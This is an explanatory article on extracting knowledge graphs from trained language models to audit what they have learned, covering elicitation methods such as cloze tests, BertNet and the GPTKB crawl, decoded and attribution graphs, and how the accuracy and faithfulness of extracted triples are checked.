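# Extracting knowledge graphs from trained language models to audit what they have learned and trace their predictions

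## Knowledge graphs, language models and what it means to extract one from the other

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. While learning to predict, it absorbs many facts and holds them in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. People can't look up a fact, such as where Miles Davis came from, by reading the weights. A knowledge graph keeps facts in a form that people can look up, as a collection of short statements that each link one thing to another by a named relation. Extracting a knowledge graph from a language model means turning what the weights hold into such statements. People try to do this mainly to audit a model, by checking what it has learned, and to trace how it gets from a question to an answer.

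Language models also help to build knowledge graphs by extracting facts from documents. The resulting graph represents what is in the documents rather than what the model has learned. *Construction of Knowledge Graph based on Language Model* (2026), a survey, also distinguishes between using models to generate graphs and mining their internal knowledge. An audit requires mining because the graph must represent the model's own knowledge.

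### Triples and graphs

The unit of a knowledge graph is the triple, a statement of the form (subject, relation, object). Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, use Miles Davis and his trumpet as their example, and five more triples turn it into a small graph:

- (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet)
- (Miles Davis, has birthplace, Alton)
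- (Alton, lies in the state, Illinois)
- (Illinois, has capital, Springfield)
- (Dallas, lies in the state, Texas)
- (Texas, has capital, Austin)

The two things a triple connects are called entities. When this graph is drawn, the eight entities are nodes and the six triples are arrows, or edges, each labelled with its relation. The phrase "knowledge graph" goes back to at least 1972, but its present popularity began when Google announced its Knowledge Graph in 2012, and definitions still vary. In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) define it inclusively as a graph of data meant to gather and convey knowledge of the real world, with entities as nodes and relations between them as edges. Wikidata, maintained by volunteers, is a prominent public example.

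The network form is useful when facts connect. None of the six triples alone gives the capital of the state containing Dallas, but you can find it by following two arrows, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Texas is the bridge entity, the intermediate entity not named in the question.

Triples suit simple statements, but a general rule such as "all capitals are cities" needs a richer notation, and a triple alone can't record the date or conditions under which it holds. Hogan and colleagues point out that a graph represents incomplete information by leaving an edge out. This is convenient, but it makes a missing edge ambiguous in a graph extracted from a model. If there is no edge for Miles Davis's birthplace, the model may lack the fact, or the extraction method may have failed to reach it.

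### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. Given the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", a transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state, and most of what follows concerns hidden states.

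Each layer adds to the hidden states in two steps, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in full. Leaving aside some rescaling, and writing x for the hidden state of one token, the steps are:

x′ = x + Attention(x and the hidden states of earlier tokens)

x″ = x′ + FeedForward(x′)

Attention moves information between tokens. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the position's vector. This is how the vector for "Davis" can come to encode that "Miles" came before it. The feed-forward step works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to get the activations of a few thousand or more "neurons", and multiplies those by a second matrix. A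 common interpretation is that this step acts as a kind of memory, in which each neuron detects a pattern in the token's vector and adds a fixed vector of its own, scaled by how well the pattern matches.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the hidden state of the final token into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. A good model gives "trumpet" a high probability. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, stress that the prediction depends on that one vector, so anything relevant that the model has computed about Miles Davis must have reached it by then.

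During training, the model is shown a passage and its weights are adjusted slightly so that the token that came next gets a higher probability; nobody enters facts directly. A later phase of training rewards answers that people rate highly, which can lead the model to output something other than its best guess at the truth.

### Why nobody can read facts off the weights

*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can read, cite and correct one item at a time, from implicit knowledge, which exists only in a model's parameters or activations. A triple in a file is explicit, but a model doesn't store the same fact as a separate entry. One difficulty in extracting it is that a single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, which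 is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, found evidence against the idea that a language model keeps each fact in a single store, even a distributed one. They took 230 facts in triple form and probed each in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false judgements. They repeated this across 105 published training snapshots of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. If every format drew on one store, a fact that the model could already produce in one format should also appear in any other format the model had mastered by then. In 47.9 per cent of 1,031 testable pairs of fact and format, it did not. For a larger model in the same family, with 32 billion parameters, the figure was 50.3 per cent.

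The same team then looked for small sets of neurons and attention heads that matter for one fact in one format. For the official languages of countries, in the model OLMo-2-7B, switching off such a set cut performance on its own fact and format by 29 to 89 per cent, while performance on other formats and facts changed by at most 8 per cent. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the search rewarded sets for being specific. It shows that such sets exist, but not whether the model itself is organised that way. The evidence from the training snapshots does not have this weakness, and it is enough to undermine the idea that the model works like a database with one entry per fact.

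Finding the parameters behind a fact would not explain how the model gets from a question to that fact during an ordinary run. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) notes this gap in studies that tie stored facts to parameters.

### Knowledge or belief

Parametric knowledge is the usual term for what a model can state or use from its weights alone, without documents or search. The term also covers falsehoods, which would not ordinarily count as knowledge.

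Whether a language model knows something depends on the definition of knowledge. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapt five definitions from philosophy to language models. They say a model believes a statement if it gives the statement high confidence relative to the alternatives. Under one strict definition, a model knows something if it is true and the model believes it, believes everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it. When they tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, it answered that platypuses are mammals and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. By the strict definition, it therefore does not know that platypuses are mammals. It does know this by another definition, which requires only a true belief with a justification, because it could explain step by step why platypuses are mammals. Under the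 most permissive definition, a model knows whatever it outputs. Fierro and colleagues advise against using that definition because it makes knowing the same as believing.

Yet most large extracted graphs satisfy only that permissive version. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues built the graph GPTKB by questioning OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), they say it fits the permissive version because it contains false and inconsistent statements. They call it a "knowledge base" by custom but consider "belief base" equally appropriate. Specialists disagree on whether models know anything. In a survey of 105 people by Fierro and colleagues, 54 per cent of the philosophers answered that language models do not know things and 11 per cent that they do. Among the computer scientists, 31 per cent answered that they do not and 34 per cent that they do.

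"Belief" is the better word for an auditor because it does not presuppose truth, but it still requires some consistency. A model that gives a different answer to every rewording has no belief worth recording. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested for this consistency by giving models cases with an unknown yes-or-no answer, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. The models received 16 different requests about each case, such as to state a probability, make a decision, or accept or refuse a bet. From some of the responses, Smolin and Wilder inferred one number between 0 and 1, the supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the others. The predictions put the responses in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time for highly capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones.

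The apparent conflict with the fragmented facts that Elhelo and colleagues reported may not be real, since their models were small. The tasks also differed. Smolin and Wilder supplied the evidence about kidney patients in the prompt and asked for a judgement, whereas a triple about Alton has to come from the weights. Their result makes it reasonable to use the term "belief" for strong models, but it isn't evidence for any particular triple.

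### Three graphs that go by the same name

Researchers speak of extracting a graph from a model when they mean one of three quite different things.

An elicited graph records what the model outputs. Someone prompts the model, for instance with a request for facts about Dallas, and stores the answers as triples. An edge from Dallas to Texas means that the model wrote this triple in reply to that prompt. It might not have done so with a different prompt, and Hu and colleagues list this dependence on the prompt among the limits of their graph.

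A decoded graph records what someone can recover from the hidden states. Hernandez and colleagues showed that for many relations a matrix W and an offset b roughly reproduce the model's own step from subject to object:

hidden state for the object ≈ W × (hidden state for the subject) + b

With W and b for "lies in the state", the edge from Dallas to Texas means that the formula turns the vector for "Dallas" into one that the model's last step decodes as "Texas". *Unveiling LLMs* (Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues, 2024) uses a different decoder. The method stores the hidden states that Llama 2 forms while it evaluates a claim, then feeds a summary of one layer's states into a second run of the same model, which generates facts such as IsDate(Christmas Day, December 25). Repeating this for every layer gives a series of graphs, with edges that appear and disappear from one layer to the next.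 A decoded edge always depends on the decoder as well as on the model.

An attribution graph records what influenced what while the model processed one prompt. Its nodes are features, directions in the hidden states that respond to recognisable concepts, which researchers find with sparse autoencoders and related tools. Ameisen and colleagues define the edge from a source feature to a target feature as a product:

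edge = (activation of the source) × (weight from source to target)

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) computed such a graph for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas help activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to activate features that promote the word "Austin". The arrow from Dallas to Texas is labelled with a number but no relation, so the reader has to supply the fact that Dallas is in Texas. The graph is also computed using a more readable substitute for parts of the model, so it remains a hypothesis until an experiment on the model itself confirms it.

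| | Elicited graph | Decoded graph | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prompts and answers | Hidden states from a run | One prompt, and a substitute for parts of the model |
| Node | A name in an answer | An entity that the decoder names | A feature active on the prompt |
| Edge from Dallas to Texas | The model wrote the triple | The decoder recovered "Texas" from the model's hidden states | The Dallas feature raised the Texas feature |
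| Label on the edge | A relation | A relation | A number |

An elicited graph and a decoded graph can disagree without a mistake in either. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J, an older open model, prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then begin the sentence a third time for the model to complete. The model's top choice was the true answer in 2 per cent of 11,891 such prompts. When they applied their linear maps to the last mention of the subject, the maps ranked the true answer first in 54 per cent. A graph elicited with those prompts would list Oslo as England's capital, and a decoded one would often list London.

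### Three questions for every edge

An audit can check whether an extracted edge is true, whether the model has learned it, and whether the model used it for a particular prediction. A reference such as Wikidata can often settle whether the edge is true. Showing that the model has learned it takes evidence from several prompt formats or from inside the model. Whether the model used it depends on the prompt, and the natural test is to interfere with the supposed step and see whether the answer changes. A graph's accuracy is the share of its triples that are true, while its faithfulness is how well it matches what the model has learned or computes, true or not.

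An invented model illustrates the difference. In every prompt format, it places Alton, the birthplace of Miles Davis, in Missouri, and when asked for the capital of the state where Davis was born, it answers "Jefferson City". Alton is actually in Illinois, across the river from Missouri. The edge (Alton, lies in the state, Missouri) is false, but the model holds it and used it to produce the answer. The same model reliably places Dallas in Texas. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answers "Austin", even when an experimenter suppresses everything to do with Texas, because it memorised the whole sentence in training. The edge from Dallas to Texas is true and the model holds it, but the model did not use it for this answer. The model also outputs that Miles Davis played the trumpet, but it says the same of the saxophonist John Coltrane and the pianist Bill Evans. The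 triple about Davis is true, but there is little reason to think the model holds it, because it gives "trumpet" for any jazz musician. A check against Wikidata would accept the Dallas and trumpet edges and reject the Alton edge, which is the only one of the three that explains a wrong answer.

*LUMOS* (2026) similarly separates what was in the training data, what the hidden states contain, which answer the model finds probable and what it finally outputs, but it uses this division to organise the analysis, not as a proven causal chain. Herrmann and Levinstein count an internal state as belief-like only if it meets four requirements, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model in producing its output.

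Intervening on a model's features can show whether it uses an intermediate fact to reach an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed its Texas features and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento" instead, so it had been using Texas to reach its answer. They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin that operated alongside this step.

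## Building a graph by questioning the model

The most direct way to extract triples from a language model is to ask for them. This method, elicitation, needs no access to weights or hidden states, so it works even on commercial models that outsiders can reach only by sending text and reading the reply. It has produced graphs of about 100 million triples. In the first attempts, researchers only tested whether a model could complete facts they already had.

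### The fill-in-the-blank test

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned existing triples into cloze prompts, which are sentences with a blank. They wrote one template by hand for each relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]", then filled in the subject and had the model rank about 21,000 candidate words for the object. They measured precision at one, the fraction of facts for which the model ranked the right word first. To keep the scoring simple, they used only objects that fit in a single token and never blanked out the subject or the relation.

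Their best model was BERT-large, a transformer from 2018 that learned to fill blanks using the words on both sides. It scored 32.3 per cent on 34,039 Wikidata facts covering 41 relations. It did best on one-to-one relations such as "capital of" (74.5 per cent) and worst on many-to-many relations (24.3 per cent).

Petroni and colleagues also scored a baseline that ignores the subject and always ranks the relation's most frequent objects first, like a model that answers "trumpet" for every jazz musician. The baseline scored 22.0 per cent both overall and on the relations where BERT-large did worst. A good part of BERT's score could therefore come from guessing a typical object.

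The scoring could also be too harsh. For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in", BERT-large gave Rome and Florence a probability of about 17 per cent each. The correct answer is Florence, but Rome ranked slightly higher, so the fact scored 0. Across the Wikidata facts, the correct object was among the top ten predictions about 60 per cent of the time.

Petroni and colleagues noticed that their results varied with the template used for a relation. They concluded that their scores were a lower bound on what a model knows, since a better wording might bring out a fact that theirs missed. That reasoning is fair for the wrong answers, but some of the correct ones may not reflect knowledge. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, describes experiments in which BERT's accuracy dropped sharply when researchers added a negation or an irrelevant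 statement to the prompt. In other experiments, BERT guessed the answer from superficial clues in the wording.

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) directly measured how wording affects models' answers. They built ParaRel, a dataset of 328 phrasings of 38 relations, and checked whether models gave the same answer to each phrasing of a relation. Every model they tested was inconsistent, though the degree varied a lot between relations. The test was fairly easy because, as *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) explains, it covered only relations with a single correct object and let models choose from a limited list of answers.

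Consistency here means the share of pairs of wordings that lead to the same answer. With n wordings there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose a model gets five versions of the question about Miles Davis's birthplace and answers "Alton", which is correct, four times and "Chicago" once. Six of the ten pairs agree, so its consistency is 0.6. A model that answers "Chicago" all five times scores 1, even though it is wrong every time. *UniArk* (2024) therefore adds a second measure that counts agreement only on correct answers. An auditor needs both measures to tell a stable false belief from an answer that shifts with the wording.

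BERT-large has 340 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. A more lasting limitation of cloze tests is that the tester must already have the triple, so the tests can't reveal facts the tester didn't think to ask about.

### Harvesting triples from attention

Wang, Liu and Song (2020), in *Language Models are Open Knowledge Graphs*, tried to obtain whole triples using a language model and a collection of text. For the sentence "Dylan is a songwriter", a separate program first picks out "Dylan" and "songwriter" as a possible subject and object. The model then processes the sentence once, and the method keeps the attention weights between each pair of words.

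The search starts at "Dylan" and moves to the later word with the strongest attention link to it. Here that word is "is", with a weight of 0.3. From "is", the strongest link leads to "songwriter", with a weight of 0.4. The search stops there because "songwriter" is the object, and it returns (Dylan, is, songwriter) with a score of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The full method keeps several of the best paths at each step and also searches from right to left.

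Three filters then remove triples with low scores, relation phrases that connect too few different pairs, and relation phrases whose words are not adjacent in the sentence. The method matches what remains to Wikidata where it can. For example, "is" becomes "occupation".

Wang and colleagues ran this method on English Wikipedia with GPT-2 XL, the largest model they tried, and compared the result with Wikidata. Precision was 31.3 per cent and recall, the share of Wikidata's facts that the method found, was 17.4 per cent. Stanford OpenIE, a program that extracts triples by analysing grammar, scored 23.3 and 13.1 per cent on the same text. On a smaller benchmark, precision was almost the same, at 62.7 per cent for the method and 61.6 per cent for Stanford OpenIE.

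It is hard to tell whether these triples come from the model or from the text. The sentence already states that Dylan is a songwriter, so a program with no stored facts about Dylan can extract that. Wang and colleagues argue that the attention weights contain the model's knowledge and that a high score means the sentence matches it. They found that larger models gave slightly better graphs and attribute this to larger models storing more, but larger models are also better at working out sentence structure.

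False sentences would be a good test. If "Dylan is a plumber" produced (Dylan, is, plumber) with as high a score as a true sentence gets, the method would be extracting facts from the text rather than from the model's knowledge. Without such a control, a graph built this way is weak evidence about what a model has learned. Another problem, raised in *Can Language Models Capture Graph Semantics?* (2022), is that attention weights lack the information needed to tell apart entities in different contexts. Wang and colleagues had to use a separate program for that too.

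### BertNet and agreement across paraphrases

Hao, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *BertNet*, did without source text. Their user describes one relation with a prompt, such as "The potential risk of A is B", and gives a few example pairs, such as eating candy and tooth decay. Two pairs can be enough. The method then does the following:

1. A separate paraphrasing program rewords the prompt until there are at least ten clearly different versions.
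2. The language model scores how well each version fits the example pairs, and versions with a better fit get more weight.
3. A search through the model's vocabulary proposes new pairs.
4. The method ranks these pairs by their weighted average score across all the prompts and keeps the top ones.

The score for a subject s and an object o under a prompt p is:

f(s, o, p) = ⅔ log P(s, o | p) + ⅓ min{log P(s | p), log P(o | p, s)}

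The first term measures the joint probability of the pair, and the second measures the probability of its less probable half. For example, two pairs might both have a joint probability of 0.005, one with separate probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01 and the other with 0.1 and 0.05. With natural logarithms, the first pair scores about −5.1 and the second about −4.5. The second ranks higher because its less probable half has a probability of 0.05 rather than 0.01.

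The second term also makes the search feasible. RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, has 50,265 tokens in its vocabulary, which gives about 2.5 billion pairs even if every name is a single token. Hao and colleagues search with the second term alone, which lets them drop a pair as soon as one name scores too low. They then calculate the full score only for the remaining pairs.

They tested the method on 12 relations of their own, including "A is capable of, but not good at, B", and asked three people to judge each triple. With RoBERTa-large and all the paraphrases, at least two of the three accepted 73 per cent of the triples. The figure was 69 per cent with only the best paraphrase and 60 per cent with the original human prompt. Accuracy fell as they went further down the ranking. For 20 relations from ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge, people accepted 88 per cent of a graph with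 6,700 triples and 55 per cent of one with 230,000.

Hao and colleagues suggest treating the triples that are consistent across prompts as the model's beliefs. But their judges assessed whether the triples were true, and the method gives more weight to prompts that fit true examples, so the experiment doesn't show how well the graph captures false beliefs. The user still has to supply each relation.

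### Crawling outward from one entity

Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, gave the model only the name of an entity and let it supply everything else. They used a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model that can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. This let them split the work into smaller tasks, each with its own prompt:

- **Other names for the subject.** The model completes "Alan Turing is also known as", three times.
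- **Relations.** After seven examples from Wikidata, the model lists relations that suit the subject, such as "educated at".
- **Other names for each relation.** Three further prompts ask for rewordings, so that "occupation" might also become "profession".
- **Objects.** The model fills in the objects for each subject and relation, and the method accepts an object only if at least two wordings of the relation produce it.

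The new objects can then become subjects, which makes this a crawl.

The object prompt also teaches the model to answer "Don't know". Cohen and colleagues looked for questions that the model got wrong and put them into the prompt with "Don't know" as the answer. For instance, when asked for Bill Clinton's children, the model might name the basketball player Klay Thompson. Five of the ten examples were questions of this kind, and the model had answered the other five correctly.

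They tested the crawl on 100 entities from 25 categories and on 20 very famous ones. They stopped one or two steps from the starting entity, partly because mistakes tend to cause more mistakes at later steps. Precision was 82 to 83 per cent for the 100 entities and 91 to 92 per cent for the famous ones. On the same 100 entities, a basic version without "Don't know" or rewording had a precision of 54.6 per cent after one step and 43.4 per cent after two.

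In a trial on 20 other entities, allowing the model to answer "Don't know" raised precision from 77.5 to 82.9 per cent and lowered the average number of facts per entity from 12.5 to 10.2. Adding both kinds of rewording raised precision to 88.3 per cent and the average number of facts to 13.0. Results varied a lot between entities, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

For most of the triples two steps out, Cohen and colleagues used an automatic check that accepted a triple if its object appeared near the top of a Google search for the subject and relation. They reviewed 1,000 of its decisions by hand and found that 4.1 per cent of the triples it accepted were wrong and 22 per cent of those it rejected were correct, so the reported precision is probably a little low.

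Letting a model answer "Don't know" is less useful for an audit than for building an accurate graph. Cohen and colleagues point out that a model may make a mistake because it is unsure or because its training data was wrong, but they do not try to separate the two. Their examples teach the model to answer "Don't know" in both cases. The hypothetical model that places Alton in Missouri could therefore learn to give that answer about Alton. The graph would become more accurate, but it would lose the false edge behind the model's answer of "Jefferson City".

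### The GPTKB pipeline

Cohen and colleagues needed many prompts for each entity, which is too expensive for a crawl of millions. Hu and colleagues replaced them with a single prompt that asks for everything the model knows about a subject. Their pipeline for GPTKB has two phases, elicitation and consolidation:

1. Put a starting entity, the seed, into a queue.
2. Take the next name from the queue and ask the model for all the triples it knows about it.
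3. Give the objects of these triples back to the model and ask which are named entities, such as people, organisations or works of art, and which are dates, web addresses or ordinary phrases.
4. Add each new named entity to the end of the queue.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to a depth of ten layers from the seed.
6. Merge relation names that appear to mean the same thing, then do the same for classes, which are the types that the model assigns to entities, such as "Person".
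7. Arrange the classes in a taxonomy, a hierarchy running from general to specific.
8. Remove duplicate entities.

The prompt in step 2 tells the model to return 50 to 100 or more facts for very popular subjects and as few as 5 or 10 for obscure ones. Without this guidance, the number of triples hardly varied between subjects. The model must return an empty list if it doesn't know the subject, and otherwise must include at least one "instanceOf" triple that gives the entity's class.

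Because new names go to the end of the queue, the crawl finishes everything one step from the seed before it moves to the second step. This is known as breadth-first search. The seed was Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who in 1945 described a machine for linking documents. Two rounds might look like this:

| Round | Subject | Some of the triples | Added to the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vannevar Bush | (Vannevar Bush, instanceOf, Person); (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT); (Vannevar Bush, birthPlace, Everett, MA) | MIT; Everett, MA |
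| 2 | MIT | (MIT, instanceOf, University); (MIT, locatedIn, Cambridge); (MIT, founded, 1861) | Cambridge |
| 2 | Everett, MA | (Everett, MA, isA, City); (Everett, MA, locatedIn, Massachusetts) | Massachusetts |

Bush's affiliation and birthplace come from the actual crawl, and the other triples are illustrations. "Person", "University", "City" and "1861" stay in the graph as objects but do not enter the queue because they are not named entities. Cambridge and Massachusetts would be subjects in round three. The actual crawl reached Alan Turing in two steps and Kyoto in three. Hu and colleagues consider the choice of seed unimportant because general knowledge is so densely connected that a crawl from almost any well-known entity should reach the same popular ones.

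The table also shows why step 6 is necessary. The model used "instanceOf" for MIT and "isA" for Everett, which mean the same thing. In the real crawl it produced 788,000 different relation names. To merge them, the pipeline sorts them by how often they occur and compares each one with all the more frequent names. A separate program turns each name into a vector, and the similarity of two names is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. A relation joins the group of its most similar predecessor if the similarity exceeds a threshold:

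threshold = 1.4 × log(uses of this relation) / log(uses of the most frequent relation)

The pipeline keeps the required similarity between 0.75 and 0.95. In the finished graph, the most frequent relation has about 3.1 million uses. If that was also roughly its count before merging, a relation with 10,000 uses would need a similarity of about 0.86. One with fewer than about 3,000 would need 0.75, and one with more than about 25,000 would need 0.95. The pipeline therefore merges rare names readily, since many are just variants, but requires a closer match to merge a common relation into another. Merging left 567,000 relations, and the same procedure cut the classes from 103,000 to 4,715.

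After the crawl, the pipeline builds the taxonomy from the model's answers to a further round of questions. It first asks the model for a few general categories, then has it rate every class from 1 (very general) to 10 (very specific). The pipeline inserts the general classes first. For each class, the model starts at the top of the hierarchy and chooses the branch it belongs to, then the branch below that, until none fits. The model then adds the class there and may create new classes in between.

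The last step is to look for duplicates, such as "John F. Kennedy" and "John Fitzgerald Kennedy". Comparing every entity with every other would take far too long, so Hu and colleagues compared only people with the same birth date. The pipeline treats two entries as the same person if their names have a similarity above 0.85 and 30 per cent of their triples are identical.

### Scale and cost

The crawl of GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, produced 101 million triples in 27 hours for $3,500. It was fast because OpenAI accepts requests in bulk, so Hu and colleagues could run up to 100 batches of 10,000 entities at once. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) later applied the method to GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models available in the summer of 2025.

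| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million |
| Entities with triples | 2.9 million | 6.1 million |
| Average triples per entity | 35 | 16 |
| Relations before and after merging | 788,000 and 567,000 | 936,000 and 381,000 |
| Classes before and after merging | 103,000 and 4,715 | 220,000 and 32,000 |
| Duration | 27 hours | 18 days |
| Cost | $3,500, including trial runs | $14,136 |

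The second graph cost about four times as much per triple, or about a seventieth of a cent. Hu and colleagues cite estimates of $2 to $6 per triple for graphs that people build by hand and 1 to 15 cents for earlier automatic projects. The comparison makes GPTKB look better than it should, because the older projects had sources to check against and their triples were more often correct.

Both crawls stopped after ten layers, a limit that *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes as artificial, so neither total measures everything that could be extracted from a model. The nearly equal totals therefore don't mean that the two models contain equal amounts of knowledge.

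A crawl can, however, find things that nobody planned to look for. Hu and colleagues argue that tests with prepared questions suffer from availability bias, because they cover only the topics that come to the tester's mind. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) also gives this as a reason for crawling. GPTKB includes 24,000 triples about hobbies and 84,000 about art styles, two relations that Hu and colleagues could not find in Wikidata.

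### Starting from a schema

In *Generating Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs from Large Language Models*, Parović, Li and Du (2025) gave up some of this openness for more control. They fixed a schema, a list of permitted entity and relation types, before asking for any facts. Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters, wrote the schema itself from a subject area, such as books, and one human-made schema as an example. The schema for books included authors, publishers, genres, awards, characters and series.

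The method then prompts the model for 20 pairs for every relation, for example 20 authors with one book each. After that, it alternates between filling in the missing details of each book and prompting for ten more books that share a feature with a known one, such as the same author.

The second task produced the most false entries, so Parović and colleagues added a self-check called Chain-of-Verification. The model lists some books, writes questions that would test each one, answers every question separately, and then revises the list. Answering separately prevents the model from just repeating what it wrote before.

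For books, Llama's graph had 26,466 entities with the self-check, 52.4 per cent of them in Wikidata, and 53,049 without it, 42.5 per cent of them in Wikidata. The self-check improved the average quality but left the graph with many fewer real entities. About 13,900 entities were in Wikidata with the check, compared with 22,500 without it. Each check also took about 40 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds to generate the list.

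Quality fell as the graph grew. After the first round of filling in details, the graph had just 309 entities, and for most kinds of entity more than 80 per cent were in Wikidata. Some of the later decline came from gaps in Wikidata and differences in spelling. Parović and colleagues examined 180 relations from the last round that had no match in Wikidata and found that 103 were correct.

A fixed schema avoids the problem of 788,000 relation names and makes graphs from different models easy to compare. But it brings back availability bias, since the graph can't include anything the schema leaves out, such as hobbies. The schema also may not reflect the model under study. Parović and colleagues, for example, also built graphs with Qwen 2.5, a Chinese open model, using schemas that Llama had generated. For an audit, a fixed schema suits a specific question, such as what a model has learned about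 a group of medicines, while an open crawl is better for finding surprises.

The self-check also suits an audit better than the "Don't know" examples of Cohen and colleagues. It removes answers that the model contradicts when asked in another way, so a false belief that the model holds consistently should remain.

### Errors that the pipeline adds

Some errors in a crawled graph come from the model and others from the procedure used to build the graph. The GPTKB website lists entity recognition, the merging of names and the taxonomy as particular difficulties.

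The number of triples per entity partly reflects the prompt. In the GPT-4o-mini graph, 860,000 entities have 10 triples and 66,000 have 50, and most of the others have close to 10 or 50. Both numbers appear in the prompt as examples of how many facts to return. An auditor should therefore not conclude that the model knows five times as much about an entity with 50 triples as about one with 10.

Entity recognition affects where the crawl can go. In early trials, Hu and colleagues saw the crawl drift into translations and facts about words because ordinary phrases had entered the queue. If the model wrongly rejects a name, the crawl loses everything it could have reached only through that name. If the model accepts an invented name, the pipeline prompts it for facts about that name, and the answer may introduce more invented names. Allowing the model to return an empty list provides some protection.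 GPT-4o-mini did so often, giving triples for only 2.9 million of the 5.8 million names it received.

The pipeline also identifies entities by name alone. In the example above, "Cambridge" enters the queue because MIT is there, but the next prompt contains only the word "Cambridge". The model may then describe the English city, and the graph would place MIT in England. One thing can also have several names. The first graph has separate entries for "Elbe", "Elbe River", "River Elbe", "river Elbe" and "The Elbe River" because the search for duplicates covered only people. That search can also miss duplicate people, since it never compares two spellings of a person's name if the model gives a different birth date for each. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) addresses these problems by separating and merging entities during the crawl, and users can inspect each decision. The resulting graph has 38.4 million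 triples about 1.6 million entities.

Wrongly merged relations are the most troublesome for an audit, because they can change what a triple means. The pipeline compares only the names of relations, not how the model used them, and names with opposite meanings can be very similar. Suppose the model writes (Alan Turing, doctoralStudentOf, Alonzo Church), which is true. If the pipeline merges "doctoralStudentOf" into "doctoralStudent", the graph will list Church as Turing's student. Errors can also build up over several merges. "Membership fee" might be merged into "membership", which has already been merged into "member", although the pipeline would never have merged "membership fee" with "member" directly. In both cases the graph contains a triple that the model never wrote, so an auditor who finds a false edge should check the model's original answer before counting it as a false belief.

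## What the extracted graphs show, and whether a second extraction agrees

Hu and colleagues took a random sample of 1,000 of GPT-4.1's 100 million triples and had a program compare each one with the web. The program classified 75.5 per cent as true, 5.0 per cent as plausible and 19.5 per cent as false.

### How many of the triples are true

Hu and colleagues had designed this kind of check for their earlier graph from GPT-4o-mini. It has three steps:

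1. Search the web for the triple's subject and object together.
2. Keep the short extracts, or snippets, from the top five results.
3. Give the triple and the snippets to a second language model, Llama 3.1, which decides whether the snippets establish the triple, make it plausible or implausible, or contradict it.

The second model is supposed to judge from the snippets alone. If it relied on what it learned in training, it would confirm falsehoods that both models had learned.

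People also judged 100 of GPT-4.1's triples and found 75 per cent true and 14 per cent false. They could not decide on the rest, mostly because parts of those triples made no sense. The sample is so small that the gap between 14 and 19.5 per cent false could be due to chance.

A newer crawl used GPT-5.1. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, report that people judged 94.5 per cent of 200 triples from it to be true. The automatic checks of all three graphs used 1,000 triples each:

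| Verdict | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
| Plausible | 61% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Implausible | 1% | – | 1.2% |
| False | 7% | 19.5% | 0.5% |

Between 31 and 92 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's triples could be correct, depending on how many of the plausible ones are. Some of the improvement since then comes from stronger models. In a comparison on about 20,000 entities per model, the web check confirmed 38 per cent of triples from GPT-4o-mini, 69 per cent from Llama 3.1 and 78 per cent from GPT-4o, the larger model in the same family.

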